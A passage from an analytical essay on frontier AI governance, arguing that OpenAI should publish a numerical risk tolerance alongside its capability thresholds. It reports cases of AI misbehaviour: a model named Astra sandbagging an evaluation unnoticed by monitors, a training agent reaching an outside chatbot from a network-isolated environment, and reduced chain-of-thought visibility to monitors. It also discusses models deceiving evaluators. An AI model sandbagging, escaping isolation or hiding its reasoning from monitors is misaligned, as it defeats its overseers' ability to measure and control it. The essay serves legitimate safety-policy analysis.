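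That answer is reasonable, but OpenAI still has to weigh Astra's better behaviour against being less able to monitor it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Sol attempts something seriously unauthorised in 10 of every million tasks and the monitors miss 10% of these attempts, so one per million tasks goes unnoticed. If Astra makes only 5 attempts per million tasks but the monitors miss 30% of them, 1.5 go unnoticed, which makes Astra more dangerous in this respect despite its better behaviour.

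The same problem could affect the evidence of good behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags depend partly on what a model writes in its chain of thought, some of that difference could come from Astra revealing less. The decoy tests are less vulnerable to this problem because testers can see an attack on a decoy.

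### Response times and acceptable risk

OpenAI published many figures in these weeks, but the posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September and the safety overview don't give a probability of severe harm, a maximum failure rate for the safeguards or a figure for the residual risk. OpenAI had said in its Frontier Governance Framework in May that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, so it may have an unpublished estimate for Astra.

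OpenAI did publish test results, costs and response times. Some of the response times are limits of a kind. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Version 2 had given no number, only an "acceptable time frame" for acting.

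An outsider can apply that number to an incident reported by 日本時事新聞. On 20 September, an agent in training sent a question to an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff missed their own deadline by a wide margin. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It later built a central control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

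Nobody can convert these times into an amount of risk without knowing what a model could do in the interval. Thirty minutes may be short enough if the danger is a model that slowly copies files, but far too long if an attack on a power grid takes ten minutes. Still, the September incident shows on a small scale what SaferAI wants. Because OpenAI had published a limit, readers could compare its conduct with that limit, which they can't do with the phrase "sufficiently minimize".

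### The rules OpenAI has written since

On 28 September, during that second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, or structured safety arguments, in AI training. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of model misbehaviour.

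This goes well beyond version 2, because it would require an argument for safety during training regardless of which threshold a model had reached. It would still need a stated risk limit, though. A safety case has to support a claim, and in aviation that claim can be that an aircraft meets the one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures. A claim only that training is "acceptably safe" would be as open to dispute as "sufficiently minimize".

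In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to release. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think that alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once employees use a model for real work, the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so OpenAI has to depend more on the model behaving well. When OpenAI releases the model externally, it also has to deal with malicious users. Monitoring is the main check on behaviour once the isolation has gone, so the loss of visibility in Astra matters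 more at these later stages.

The November account comes closer than anything in version 2 to describing what a Critical model needs, but it explains current practice and does not replace the Preparedness Framework. On 28 September OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new Preparedness Framework among its items from 7 October to 9 November, so the rewrite had apparently not appeared almost twelve weeks after the company announced it.

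In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This limit would still concern capability, as the High and Critical thresholds do, and would not state an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

### What a stated tolerance would have changed

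OpenAI could have set a risk tolerance before Astra existed. In April 2025 it did not know which safeguards a Critical model would need, and it could plausibly say that it could not design them until such a model was close, but it could already have decided how much risk to accept. Suppose it had written then that no model may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a cyberattack large enough to meet its definition of severe harm. If its staff estimated in August 2026 that Astra without safeguards would add 1 in 50, the safeguards would have had to cut the risk by a factor of 200. Staff could still have argued about how much risk Astra added and how much the safeguards reduced it, but they could not have set the requirement to match the safeguards they had managed to build.

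OpenAI might have released Astra on the same day even if it had stated a risk tolerance. It restricted the most dangerous uses, and its staff may have believed the remaining risk was far below any limit they would have chosen. A stated tolerance also would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which began with a misjudgement of what a model could do.

A risk tolerance would also have had to account for the harm that safeguards can cause, not only for attacks carried out with Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI accepts that Astra's restrictions will stop some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to repair their systems. If attackers have other tools, each flaw that defenders fail to fix adds to the danger.

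Where a number would have mattered most is after the release. OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and that it planned to reduce unnecessary interruptions and open the advanced cybersecurity functions to more people. Each such step can look small. If each of five steps raised the risk by 30%, the total would be

1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7

times what it was on the day of release. With a published limit, OpenAI would have to check the running total against it at every step. Under the current wording, the Safety Advisory Group could find at each step that the safeguards still sufficiently minimized the risk.

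## The case for capability-based triggers

OpenAI does not explain in the Preparedness Framework why it states no risk tolerance. The closest it comes in its published policies is a remark in its April 2025 transparency report that some risks are hard to quantify and need expert judgement. But it does explain why it tracks capabilities, and those reasons, together with the problems that independent researchers see in numerical limits, make a strong case for its approach.

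### Measuring ability before anyone is hurt

A more capable model affects the likelihood of an AI-assisted attack mainly by changing how often attempts succeed. OpenAI can test for that before releasing the model, but it cannot count the world's would-be terrorists. Similarly, a town uses the river's height to decide when to close its floodgates because the height changes daily, is easy to measure, and rises before houses flood.

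OpenAI tracks only abilities it can measure. It wants tests that can keep up with its releases, because advances in reasoning let it deploy better models more often. Staff can rerun an automated test on every new model, but a new study of how many people want to make biological weapons would take much longer and would probably find about the same number as the last one.

A low test result can also rule out a risk by itself, as OpenAI believed it did for its own models until April 2025. If a model can't help anyone make a pathogen, it doesn't matter how many people ask or how good the filters are, and nobody has to estimate the probability of harm.

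Google DeepMind reasons similarly in its Frontier Safety Framework, first issued in 2024. Its researchers trace the paths by which a model could cause severe harm and look for the minimum capability a model would need to contribute. They call this a critical capability level, and aim to test models early enough to be warned before one reaches it. If they have found the true minimum, a model below it cannot contribute to the harm by that path, so the threshold is a sensible place to start taking precautions.

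This method is less useful once a model has passed the minimum, because the harm is then possible and developers need to know how likely it has become. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers such as DeepMind and OpenAI seemed to consider mostly whether a model could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. They warn that this can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences. An estimate of likelihood could therefore sometimes justify a higher threshold. The minimum is also rarely sharp. Even a search engine gives a would-be poisoner some help, so setting the level involves deciding how much extra help is too much.

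Testers also depend on the model doing its best. One of OpenAI's Research Categories is "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than it would in real use. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it plans either to use a test method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound for the model's true ability. That is sensible, but an upper bound is an estimate rather than a measurement. Undetected sandbagging is no longer a remote problem, since OpenAI's monitors failed to notice when Astra followed an instruction to do badly in an evaluation.

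### Harms that have never happened

OpenAI also has reason to watch capabilities when a disaster would have no precedent. The Preparedness Framework notes that past deployments provide information about existing risks, but that new deployments may require significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

Experience gives almost no information about the probability of such harms. As a rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* years, its yearly probability could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. Thirty years without an AI-assisted pandemic would be compatible with a yearly probability of about 1 in 10. To show from experience alone that the probability is below 1 in 10,000, the world would have to wait

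3 × 10,000 = 30,000 years

Analysts therefore have to rely on models and expert opinion, which Koessler and colleagues consider less reliable than data from past incidents. They add that nobody holds all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on attackers and society's weak points. Koessler and colleagues see unreliable risk estimates as the main problem with numerical limits and conclude that, for now, such limits should inform decisions but not determine them.

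This is a good reason not to release or withhold a model because of a single number, but capability thresholds still require estimates. OpenAI defines High as an ability that "significantly" increases an existing risk, and nobody can judge that without some view of the risk with and without that ability. If that view stays informal, thresholds in different fields may correspond to very different levels of risk. Suppose a model just at High, without safeguards, would add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly probability of severe harm in biology but 1 in 20 in cybersecurity. OpenAI would then start requiring safeguards at High in both fields, even though the added risk in cybersecurity would be fifty times greater.

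One argument Koessler and colleagues give for numerical limits is that the same unit can be used for every risk. They concede that a company could get the same benefit by comparing estimates without setting a limit, but they think a limit adds some assurance that the company will act on the estimates.

### Judgement, incentives and values

OpenAI prefers a "holistic judgment" to a fixed rule, and the tests of Astra illustrate why. Astra scored 100% on a test that may have overlapped with its training data, so staff had to write a new one and bring in experts. They could not have used a formula written in 2025 to combine the results. But judgment is compatible with a numerical limit. The FAA asks for engineering judgment alongside its calculations. Similarly, a group of experts could weigh very different kinds of evidence, agree on a range for the risk, and compare that range with a limit.

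Another objection to numerical limits is that AI models, like electricity, have too many uses for their makers to foresee or answer for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues take this seriously but point out that courts face the same problem, and that the law does not hold people responsible for everything they help to cause. Regulators would have to specify which effects count. The best candidates are single events that do great damage and for which no company building on the model could be held responsible instead. OpenAI has already narrowed the scope this way by restricting its Preparedness Framework to a few routes to severe harm, so it could set a risk tolerance for biological attacks without considering everything else people do with ChatGPT.

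The variety and speed of AI development are also an argument for numerical limits. A regulator that states how much risk is acceptable can let companies find the safeguards, instead of prescribing measures that may soon be out of date. But the regulator then has to check the companies' risk estimates, and may have to make its own.

Koessler and colleagues also warn that a limit gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. But they argue that it guards against motivated reasoning, because a company that has already built a model has strong incentives to find the risk acceptable. Suppose staff estimate that a finished model poses a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year. Without a limit, leaders who want to release it can decide that risk is acceptable. If they have already committed to 1 in 10,000, somebody has to find a reason to cut the estimate to a fifth, so the temptation remains but shifts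 from the standard to the estimate.

That is still an improvement if outsiders can examine the estimate. They can check a claim that the safeguards stop 99% of attempts, unlike an opinion that a risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate each step of an attack so that no one person controls the result. This helps less if the assessors share a bias. If each of five steps has a 30% chance of success, the whole attack has about a 1 in 400 chance (0.3⁵). If every assessor is a little optimistic and estimates 20%, the result is about 1 in 3,100 (0.2⁵), almost eight times lower.

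Capability thresholds have the same weakness as risk estimates. OpenAI itself judges whether a model it wants to sell has reached High, so its staff have a motive to decide that it has not. They resisted that motive with ChatGPT agent and again with Astra, but a company could also resist the temptation to understate a risk.

The value judgements are harder to deal with. Anyone who sets a limit must decide how much to spend to save a life, how much future generations matter, and how cautious to be when nobody knows the odds. Societies have not agreed on these questions even for familiar dangers. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. They answer that AI companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they develop or release a model,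 and that the difficulty is a reason to start the discussion early. This seems right, although it leaves open whether a company should choose the number.

### Whether AI resembles aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear power show that an industry can work with numerical limits, but both have decades of failure records. AI developers have nothing comparable for catastrophic misuse. Records alone do not explain aviation's success, however. No new type of aircraft has flown long enough for anyone to confirm from experience that it has fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Engineers can calculate a figure like that from the failure rates of parts that fail often enough to count. If an aircraft would crash only when two independent pumps fail in the same hour, and each fails about once in 32,000 hours, the probability per hour is

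1/32,000 × 1/32,000 ≈ 1 in a billion

AI developers can likewise measure how often each layer of safeguards fails. But multiplying these failure rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. Engineers also understand pumps much better than anyone understands AI models. A clever prompt that gets past a model's refusals may also fool the classifier behind it. If each layer misses 1 in 100 harmful requests, the two together could miss anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The comparison with nuclear safety is weakest for deliberate attacks, which Britain's nuclear regulator leaves out of its numerical framework.

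Both industries also differ from AI in that regulators decide how much risk is acceptable and firms have to comply. This is a reason not to ask OpenAI to choose its own tolerance, but it is at least as strong an objection to the present arrangement, in which OpenAI chooses one without publishing it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk limits for AI, and encourage companies to experiment with limits in the meantime.

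Those regulators also didn't wait for a scientific way to choose a number. According to Koessler and colleagues, most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. Few appear to have weighed costs and benefits systematically, with the main exception in shipping. So the older industries had better evidence for estimating risks than AI developers have, but not a much better method for deciding how much risk to accept.

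American nuclear regulation is the closest parallel to what OpenAI could do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) states its safety goals as levels of risk, which it developed by consulting the public and comparing nuclear power with coal, the main competitor at the time. The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether plants need new general requirements, including changes to operating plants. The regulator thus uses uncertain risk numbers to help write rules about things that plant staff can inspect.

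Koessler and colleagues call this an indirect use of risk limits and note that it is less common than comparing each decision with a limit. It would suit AI well because it requires less precise estimates. OpenAI's testers could keep asking whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, but OpenAI would have chosen that question, and the safeguards that depend on the answer, based on a stated level of risk.

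### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a much simpler kind of capability trigger. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. If it gives probability *p*₁ to the first token that actually appears, *p*₂ to the second, and so on for *N* tokens, its average loss is

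*L* = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*

where *p*ₙ is the probability of the last token. With natural logarithms, perplexity is e^*L*. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower figure therefore means a better model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These scores must be values of *L*, since perplexity itself can't be less than 1.

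Pachocki suggested "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by developing a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. He predicted further "transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He did not know what they would be, and thought developers might not yet be testing for them.

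On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in their proposal for limits on superintelligence. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". They argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, but did not specify the first limit, the penalties or who would check compliance.

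High and Critical describe only dangers that OpenAI has thought of. A limit based on a general measure might also give warning of dangers that nobody has foreseen, and it can do so before a model has gone through reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that the loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was replying to Pachocki's essay rather than to Altman and Brockman. He welcomed the essay and published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets them out. One is that the loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's own models, using a composite score of overall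 ability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while letting through o3, the more capable model. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though its models improved greatly through later stages of training. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology during that period, and a perplexity limit would probably have given no warning.

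Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could game the measure with almost no effort, by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity would be harder to game than most other plausible measures, but accepts that a developer could easily and deliberately worsen its model's score on a particular set of text.

Even honestly reported scores can be misleading, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other splits it into 160, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to an unadjusted limit. OpenAI employees replied that they had made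 no specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. For instance, dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models behave in ways people do not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes Anthropic's related concern that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. This could also happen under OpenAI's halt at Critical if researchers kept improving their methods on smaller models.

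Capability might still improve about half as fast under a perplexity limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on an index of general ability rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov questions how well this result applies to companies like OpenAI, especially if a cap gave them a strong incentive to focus on the later stages of training.

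Kaplan therefore wants developers to also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This is closer to the Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI tests finished models for particular dangerous abilities. The disagreement shows a trade-off between ease of measurement and relevance to harm. Perplexity is simple to calculate but a poor guide to what a finished model can do. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds are more relevant, but their definitions require much interpretation. An estimate of risk is more relevant still and the hardest to make. OpenAI has already accepted some imprecision in exchange for relevance by using High and Critical, so imprecision alone cannot be its reason for ignoring risk estimates.

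Kaplan's point about gaming applies to other measures too. Critics object that risk limits reward low estimates of risk, but companies would have a similar incentive to manipulate perplexity, even though it is far easier to define. Someone outside the company needs to check any measure that can delay a product.

The measure also does not determine where the limit should be. Pachocki's milestone for monitoring is more concrete than "sufficiently minimize", but someone would still have to decide how many dangerous actions a successor to today's monitors could be allowed to miss. Choosing 0.75 instead of 0.70 as the first limit would likewise require judging how dangerous models are at each score and how much danger is acceptable.

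### Two separate claims

The town with the river gauge has the same problem. It is right to close the floodgates based on the water level, but somebody has to choose that level. The choice depends on how high the water must be to flood the houses, how long the gates take to shut, and how often the town is prepared to be flooded. Having a good gauge is no reason to keep secret how often the town will accept flooding.

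OpenAI's approach combines two claims, that capabilities should trigger safeguards and that OpenAI need not state how much risk it accepts. The ease of testing, the lack of a track record and the need to act early all support the first claim. Koessler and colleagues accept the first claim but still want a stated risk limit as the basis for the thresholds. SaferAI's argument also does not require OpenAI to give up its thresholds.

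The arguments for not stating a risk tolerance are weaker. A published number could suggest more precision than anyone has, but OpenAI could publish a range and explain its uncertainty. OpenAI could also object that a private company has no right to decide how much risk the public should bear. This is a serious objection to OpenAI having the final word, but OpenAI already makes such a decision whenever it releases a model above a threshold. If OpenAI stated its limit, a regulator could at least reject or replace that limit.

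OpenAI's own statements make its failure to state a risk tolerance harder to defend. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it evaluates "the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur" once its safeguards are in place, so likelihood is already part of its decisions. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. If the public should decide that, it has at least as strong a claim to know what chance of thousands of deaths OpenAI considers acceptable.

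## Proposals for deriving thresholds from a stated tolerance

OpenAI could keep High and Critical as its triggers and still derive them from a stated tolerance. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, which differ mainly in how much they rely on probability estimates.

### From a tolerance to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first state its risk tolerance. Its staff then build risk models, which trace how an AI model's capabilities could harm people. They use these risk models to work out the capability at which the risk would exceed the tolerance without safeguards, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. That capability becomes the threshold, and testers can then check each new AI model for the capability alone.

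Most of the difficult choices come in the first step. A tolerance of "1 in 10,000 a year" means little until the company says which harms it covers. A limit that covers fewer routes to harm should be stricter, because those routes make up less of the total risk. American regulators of rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. If OpenAI divided one tolerance among its three tracked categories, the limit for each would likewise have to be stricter than the overall tolerance.

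The company also has to decide what period and which consequences the limit covers. A limit on harm within twelve months would fit a business's yearly planning but miss harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to make. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might cover harm by people who misuse a model but leave out indirect effects, such as harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Where a danger already exists without AI, they would usually limit the risk that the model adds and state it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

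Whoever sets the level then has to weigh benefits, the cost of safeguards, and uncertainty. Greater benefits can justify a looser limit, but someone has to measure them. Maritime regulators used airlines' revenue to estimate how much benefit society expects in return for the risk of one death, then applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue misses benefits such as scientific advances. For example, a discovery made with a $20 subscription would count as $20 of benefit.

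Expensive safeguards can also justify a looser limit. A regulator that combines a ceiling with a duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), as Britain's nuclear regulator does, can instead keep the ceiling fixed regardless of what safeguards cost.

Uncertainty forces a choice between two kinds of error, since a loose limit will sometimes let through a dangerous model and a strict one will sometimes hold back a safe one. Koessler and colleagues favour a wider margin where the harm would be larger or harder to reverse. The Dutch nuclear regulator builds a similar caution into its formula, which allows an accident that kills 10 × *N* people a yearly probability of

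1/100,000 ÷ *N*²

The limit is 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths (*N* = 1) and 1 in a billion for a thousand (*N* = 100). The second limit is a hundred times stricter than it would be if the regulator had divided by *N* alone. OpenAI defines severe harm in thousands of deaths, so a similar choice would matter a great deal there.

The procedure is weakest at the risk models. Koessler and colleagues consider a complete set extremely difficult to build and suggest starting with a few key scenarios, but the tolerance is supposed to cover every route to harm, including those that staff leave out. Another weakness is that the tolerance only informs the choice of threshold. A company could find that a threshold allows too much risk and leave it unchanged, either because it distrusts the estimate or because the capability is very beneficial. The second reason is hard to defend, since the company would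 already have counted the benefits when it set the tolerance. Koessler and colleagues also suggest a better option, which is to require a company that exceeds the tolerance to tell its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests with outsiders.

### Pairing capabilities with safeguards

SaferAI's procedure also specifies how well the safeguards must work. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) uses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a sign of how dangerous a model is, such as its score on a test of hacking ability. A key control indicator is a sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the number of times a month that users get around it. Staff set thresholds on both and pair them, so that a model with a given risk score needs safeguards with a given control score. If the safeguards fall short, the company must pause development until they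 improve.

In an example that Campos and colleagues label fictional, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must have a certain level of security against theft. This requirement is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The example is incomplete because security against theft does not stop a paying customer from using the model in an attack.

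The tolerance, the risk score and the control score depend on each other, so anyone who fixes two of them has fixed the third. OpenAI's High threshold in biology can serve as an example. Every figure in it is invented. Suppose OpenAI will accept a yearly probability of at most 1 in 10,000 that its model leads to an attack that kills 1,000 people or more, and that 50 people a year make a serious attempt to use the model for one. Call the tolerance *T*, the number of attempts *A*, the chance of success that the model's help adds to each attempt *s*, and the share of attempts that the safeguards fail to stop *f*. The added risk is about *A* × *f* × *s*, so the company stays within its tolerance if

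*f* ≤ *T* / (*A* × *s*)

Suppose also that experts have linked *s* to the model's score on a test of laboratory help, and that *s* rises tenfold with every 20 points:

| Score on the test | Chance of success added per attempt (*s*) | Yearly risk without safeguards | Highest permitted failure rate (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100% |
| 40 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
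| 60 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 80 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10 | 0.1% |

If a model meets OpenAI's definition of High at a score of 60, its safeguards may fail against at most one attempt in a hundred:

*f* ≤ (1/10,000) / (50 × 1/5,000) = 1%

The Safety Advisory Group would then have a pass mark where the Preparedness Framework now has "sufficiently minimize".

The table also shows where to set the threshold. Without safeguards, a model that scores 20 would just reach the tolerance, so safeguards have to start at that score. A company that waited until 60 could release an unprotected model that scores 50 and exceed its tolerance about thirtyfold. Critics who say OpenAI's High threshold comes too late could use such a table to show how late it is.

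If the best available safeguards fail against 2% of attempts, the company can develop models only up to a score of about 54. Campos and colleagues expect this to be common, because developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks and can more easily vary how capable their models are. But pausing development seems stricter than their reasoning requires here. The public cannot send requests to an unreleased model, so withholding it would bring *A* close to zero and leave mainly the danger of theft or misuse by staff. OpenAI's rule at High, which holds back only deployment, could satisfy the same tolerance if its security controls were good enough. Pausing development makes more sense for a model that might cause harm by itself during training.

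OpenAI would have to be careful about what it counts as a failure. Suppose a filter misses 1 in 1,000 harmful prompts, which looks ten times better than the 1% in the example. If an attacker sends 1,000 different prompts, each with an independent chance of getting through, and nobody suspends the account, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The 1% refers to attackers, so a published refusal rate for single prompts would not show that OpenAI had met it.

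The table's least reliable column turns a test score into a chance of success. Campos and colleagues admit that current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that a given safeguard target keeps risk below the tolerance. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025) criticizes their framework for depending on risk modelling but giving little detail on how to assess the risks.

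One proposal is a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The organisers might ask which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to add 10 percentage points to the probability that a criminal group gets malware into an S&P 500 company. A test made up of those tasks would then link a model's score to an estimate of real-world risk.

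SaferAI's researchers later worked out this step in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They first estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then judge how a model's test scores would change each factor in the risk model, such as the chance that one stage of an attack succeeds. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a range for the total risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks, and nine experts took part in its Delphi study.

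If the experts' estimates of *s* at a score of 60 in the invented example ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500, the permitted failure rate would range from 10% to 0.1%. A cautious company would aim for 0.1%. To confirm that rate at the usual 95% confidence level, it would need about 3,000 independent simulated attackers to all fail, ten times as many as for 1%. The company could correct its other estimates after release. For example, if monitoring revealed 500 serious attempts a year instead of 50, every permitted failure rate in the table would fall to a tenth of its value.

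### Limits relative to what people can already do

Raman and colleagues also think thresholds should ideally come with an explicit tolerance and estimates of likelihood, but their recommendations are for developers who have neither. There is good reason to expect that developers will lack such estimates, because these likelihoods are hard to estimate. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific once estimated that laboratory accidents could cause a pandemic every 560 to 13,000 years, a 23-fold range, and other experts still heavily contested the estimate because of its assumptions.

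Some of their limits are purely qualitative. For example, a model poses an intolerable risk if it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities. To measure this, they tentatively suggest checking whether a model can distinguish tests from real use at least 60% of the time (random guessing would be right 50% of the time). They concede that a deceptive model could hide this ability by answering at random.

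Others measure how much a model adds to what people can already do. For weapons of mass destruction, researchers would run an uplift study, in which some participants plan an attack with the model and the internet while others have only the internet. OpenAI has run a study of this type for biology. The risk is intolerable if, at any stage of an attack, the model does one of the following:

- raises the probability of success by at least 25 percentage points
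- raises the accuracy or completeness of the attack plan by at least 25 percentage points
- on other kinds of scale, takes a novice at least halfway to an expert's level, provided the gain is 10 points or more

These figures make Raman and colleagues' general standard of a "substantial" increase in risk measurable. Researchers can apply the limits without knowing how many terrorists there are, which is a major advantage. But a model can stay within the limit for each stage and still make a novice several times more likely to complete the whole attack. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack has five stages and a novice has a 40% chance of completing each one. A model that raises every chance to 60% adds only 20 points at each stage, which is within the limits, but the chance of completing the whole attack rises from 0.4⁵, about 1%, to 0.6⁵, about 8%.

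The 25-point limit also implies an unstated tolerance. Raman and colleagues compare it to an early-warning level that Anthropic used, and do not derive it from an acceptable number of deaths or attacks. If 10 points would already lead to more attacks than society will accept, the limit is too high, and no uplift study could show this.

Raman and colleagues disagree with SaferAI, whose scheme allows any capability if the safeguards are good enough. They argue that some limits should ignore safeguards altogether, because when they were writing, in February 2025, people could get around virtually all of them. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in one set of tests, which is a sign of progress since then, but the example above would require much more. Ignoring safeguards is clearly right for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove them.

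### Who should choose the number

None of these procedures produces the tolerance, and their proponents agree that AI companies should not have the final say over it. Koessler and colleagues prefer that regulators decide, because a company that accepts more risk keeps the extra revenue while much of the extra harm would fall on people outside the company. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process, as the FAA does for aircraft on behalf of the American public. Until that happens, they want companies to set their own.

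Raman and colleagues cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. Third parties could include independent bodies as well as governments, so the survey supports taking the choice away from companies more strongly than it supports giving it to regulators. Almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt a model's development or deployment immediately once it breached a threshold.

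National regulators have a legitimacy problem too. OpenAI has customers worldwide, and Koessler and colleagues note that a tolerance for AI may have to cover harm anywhere. Raman and colleagues add that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be a catastrophe for a poorer one. If an American regulator set the limit on pandemic risk, most of the people at risk would have had no vote. This is a reason for countries to agree on a ceiling, but hardly a reason to leave the choice to OpenAI, which answers to far fewer people than a government does.

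In September 2025 The Future Society, a nonprofit, and its partners called for governments to agree on enforceable "red lines" for AI. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), 76 experts from 16 countries later met in private to identify unacceptable risks. A red line can replace a risk tolerance when it forbids something a company controls, such as giving a model access to weapons. But if it forbids an outcome, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, someone still has to say what chance of that outcome is too high.

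Members of the public can say what they value, even if they cannot estimate how often a filter fails. A consultation could ask them how much worse one disaster with a thousand deaths is than a thousand separate deaths, a judgement on which the Dutch formula depends. It could also ask which benefits would justify a higher risk. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, invited public comments in *Seeking your views: public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Such work has not yet settled on a number. In August 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* still described it as unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

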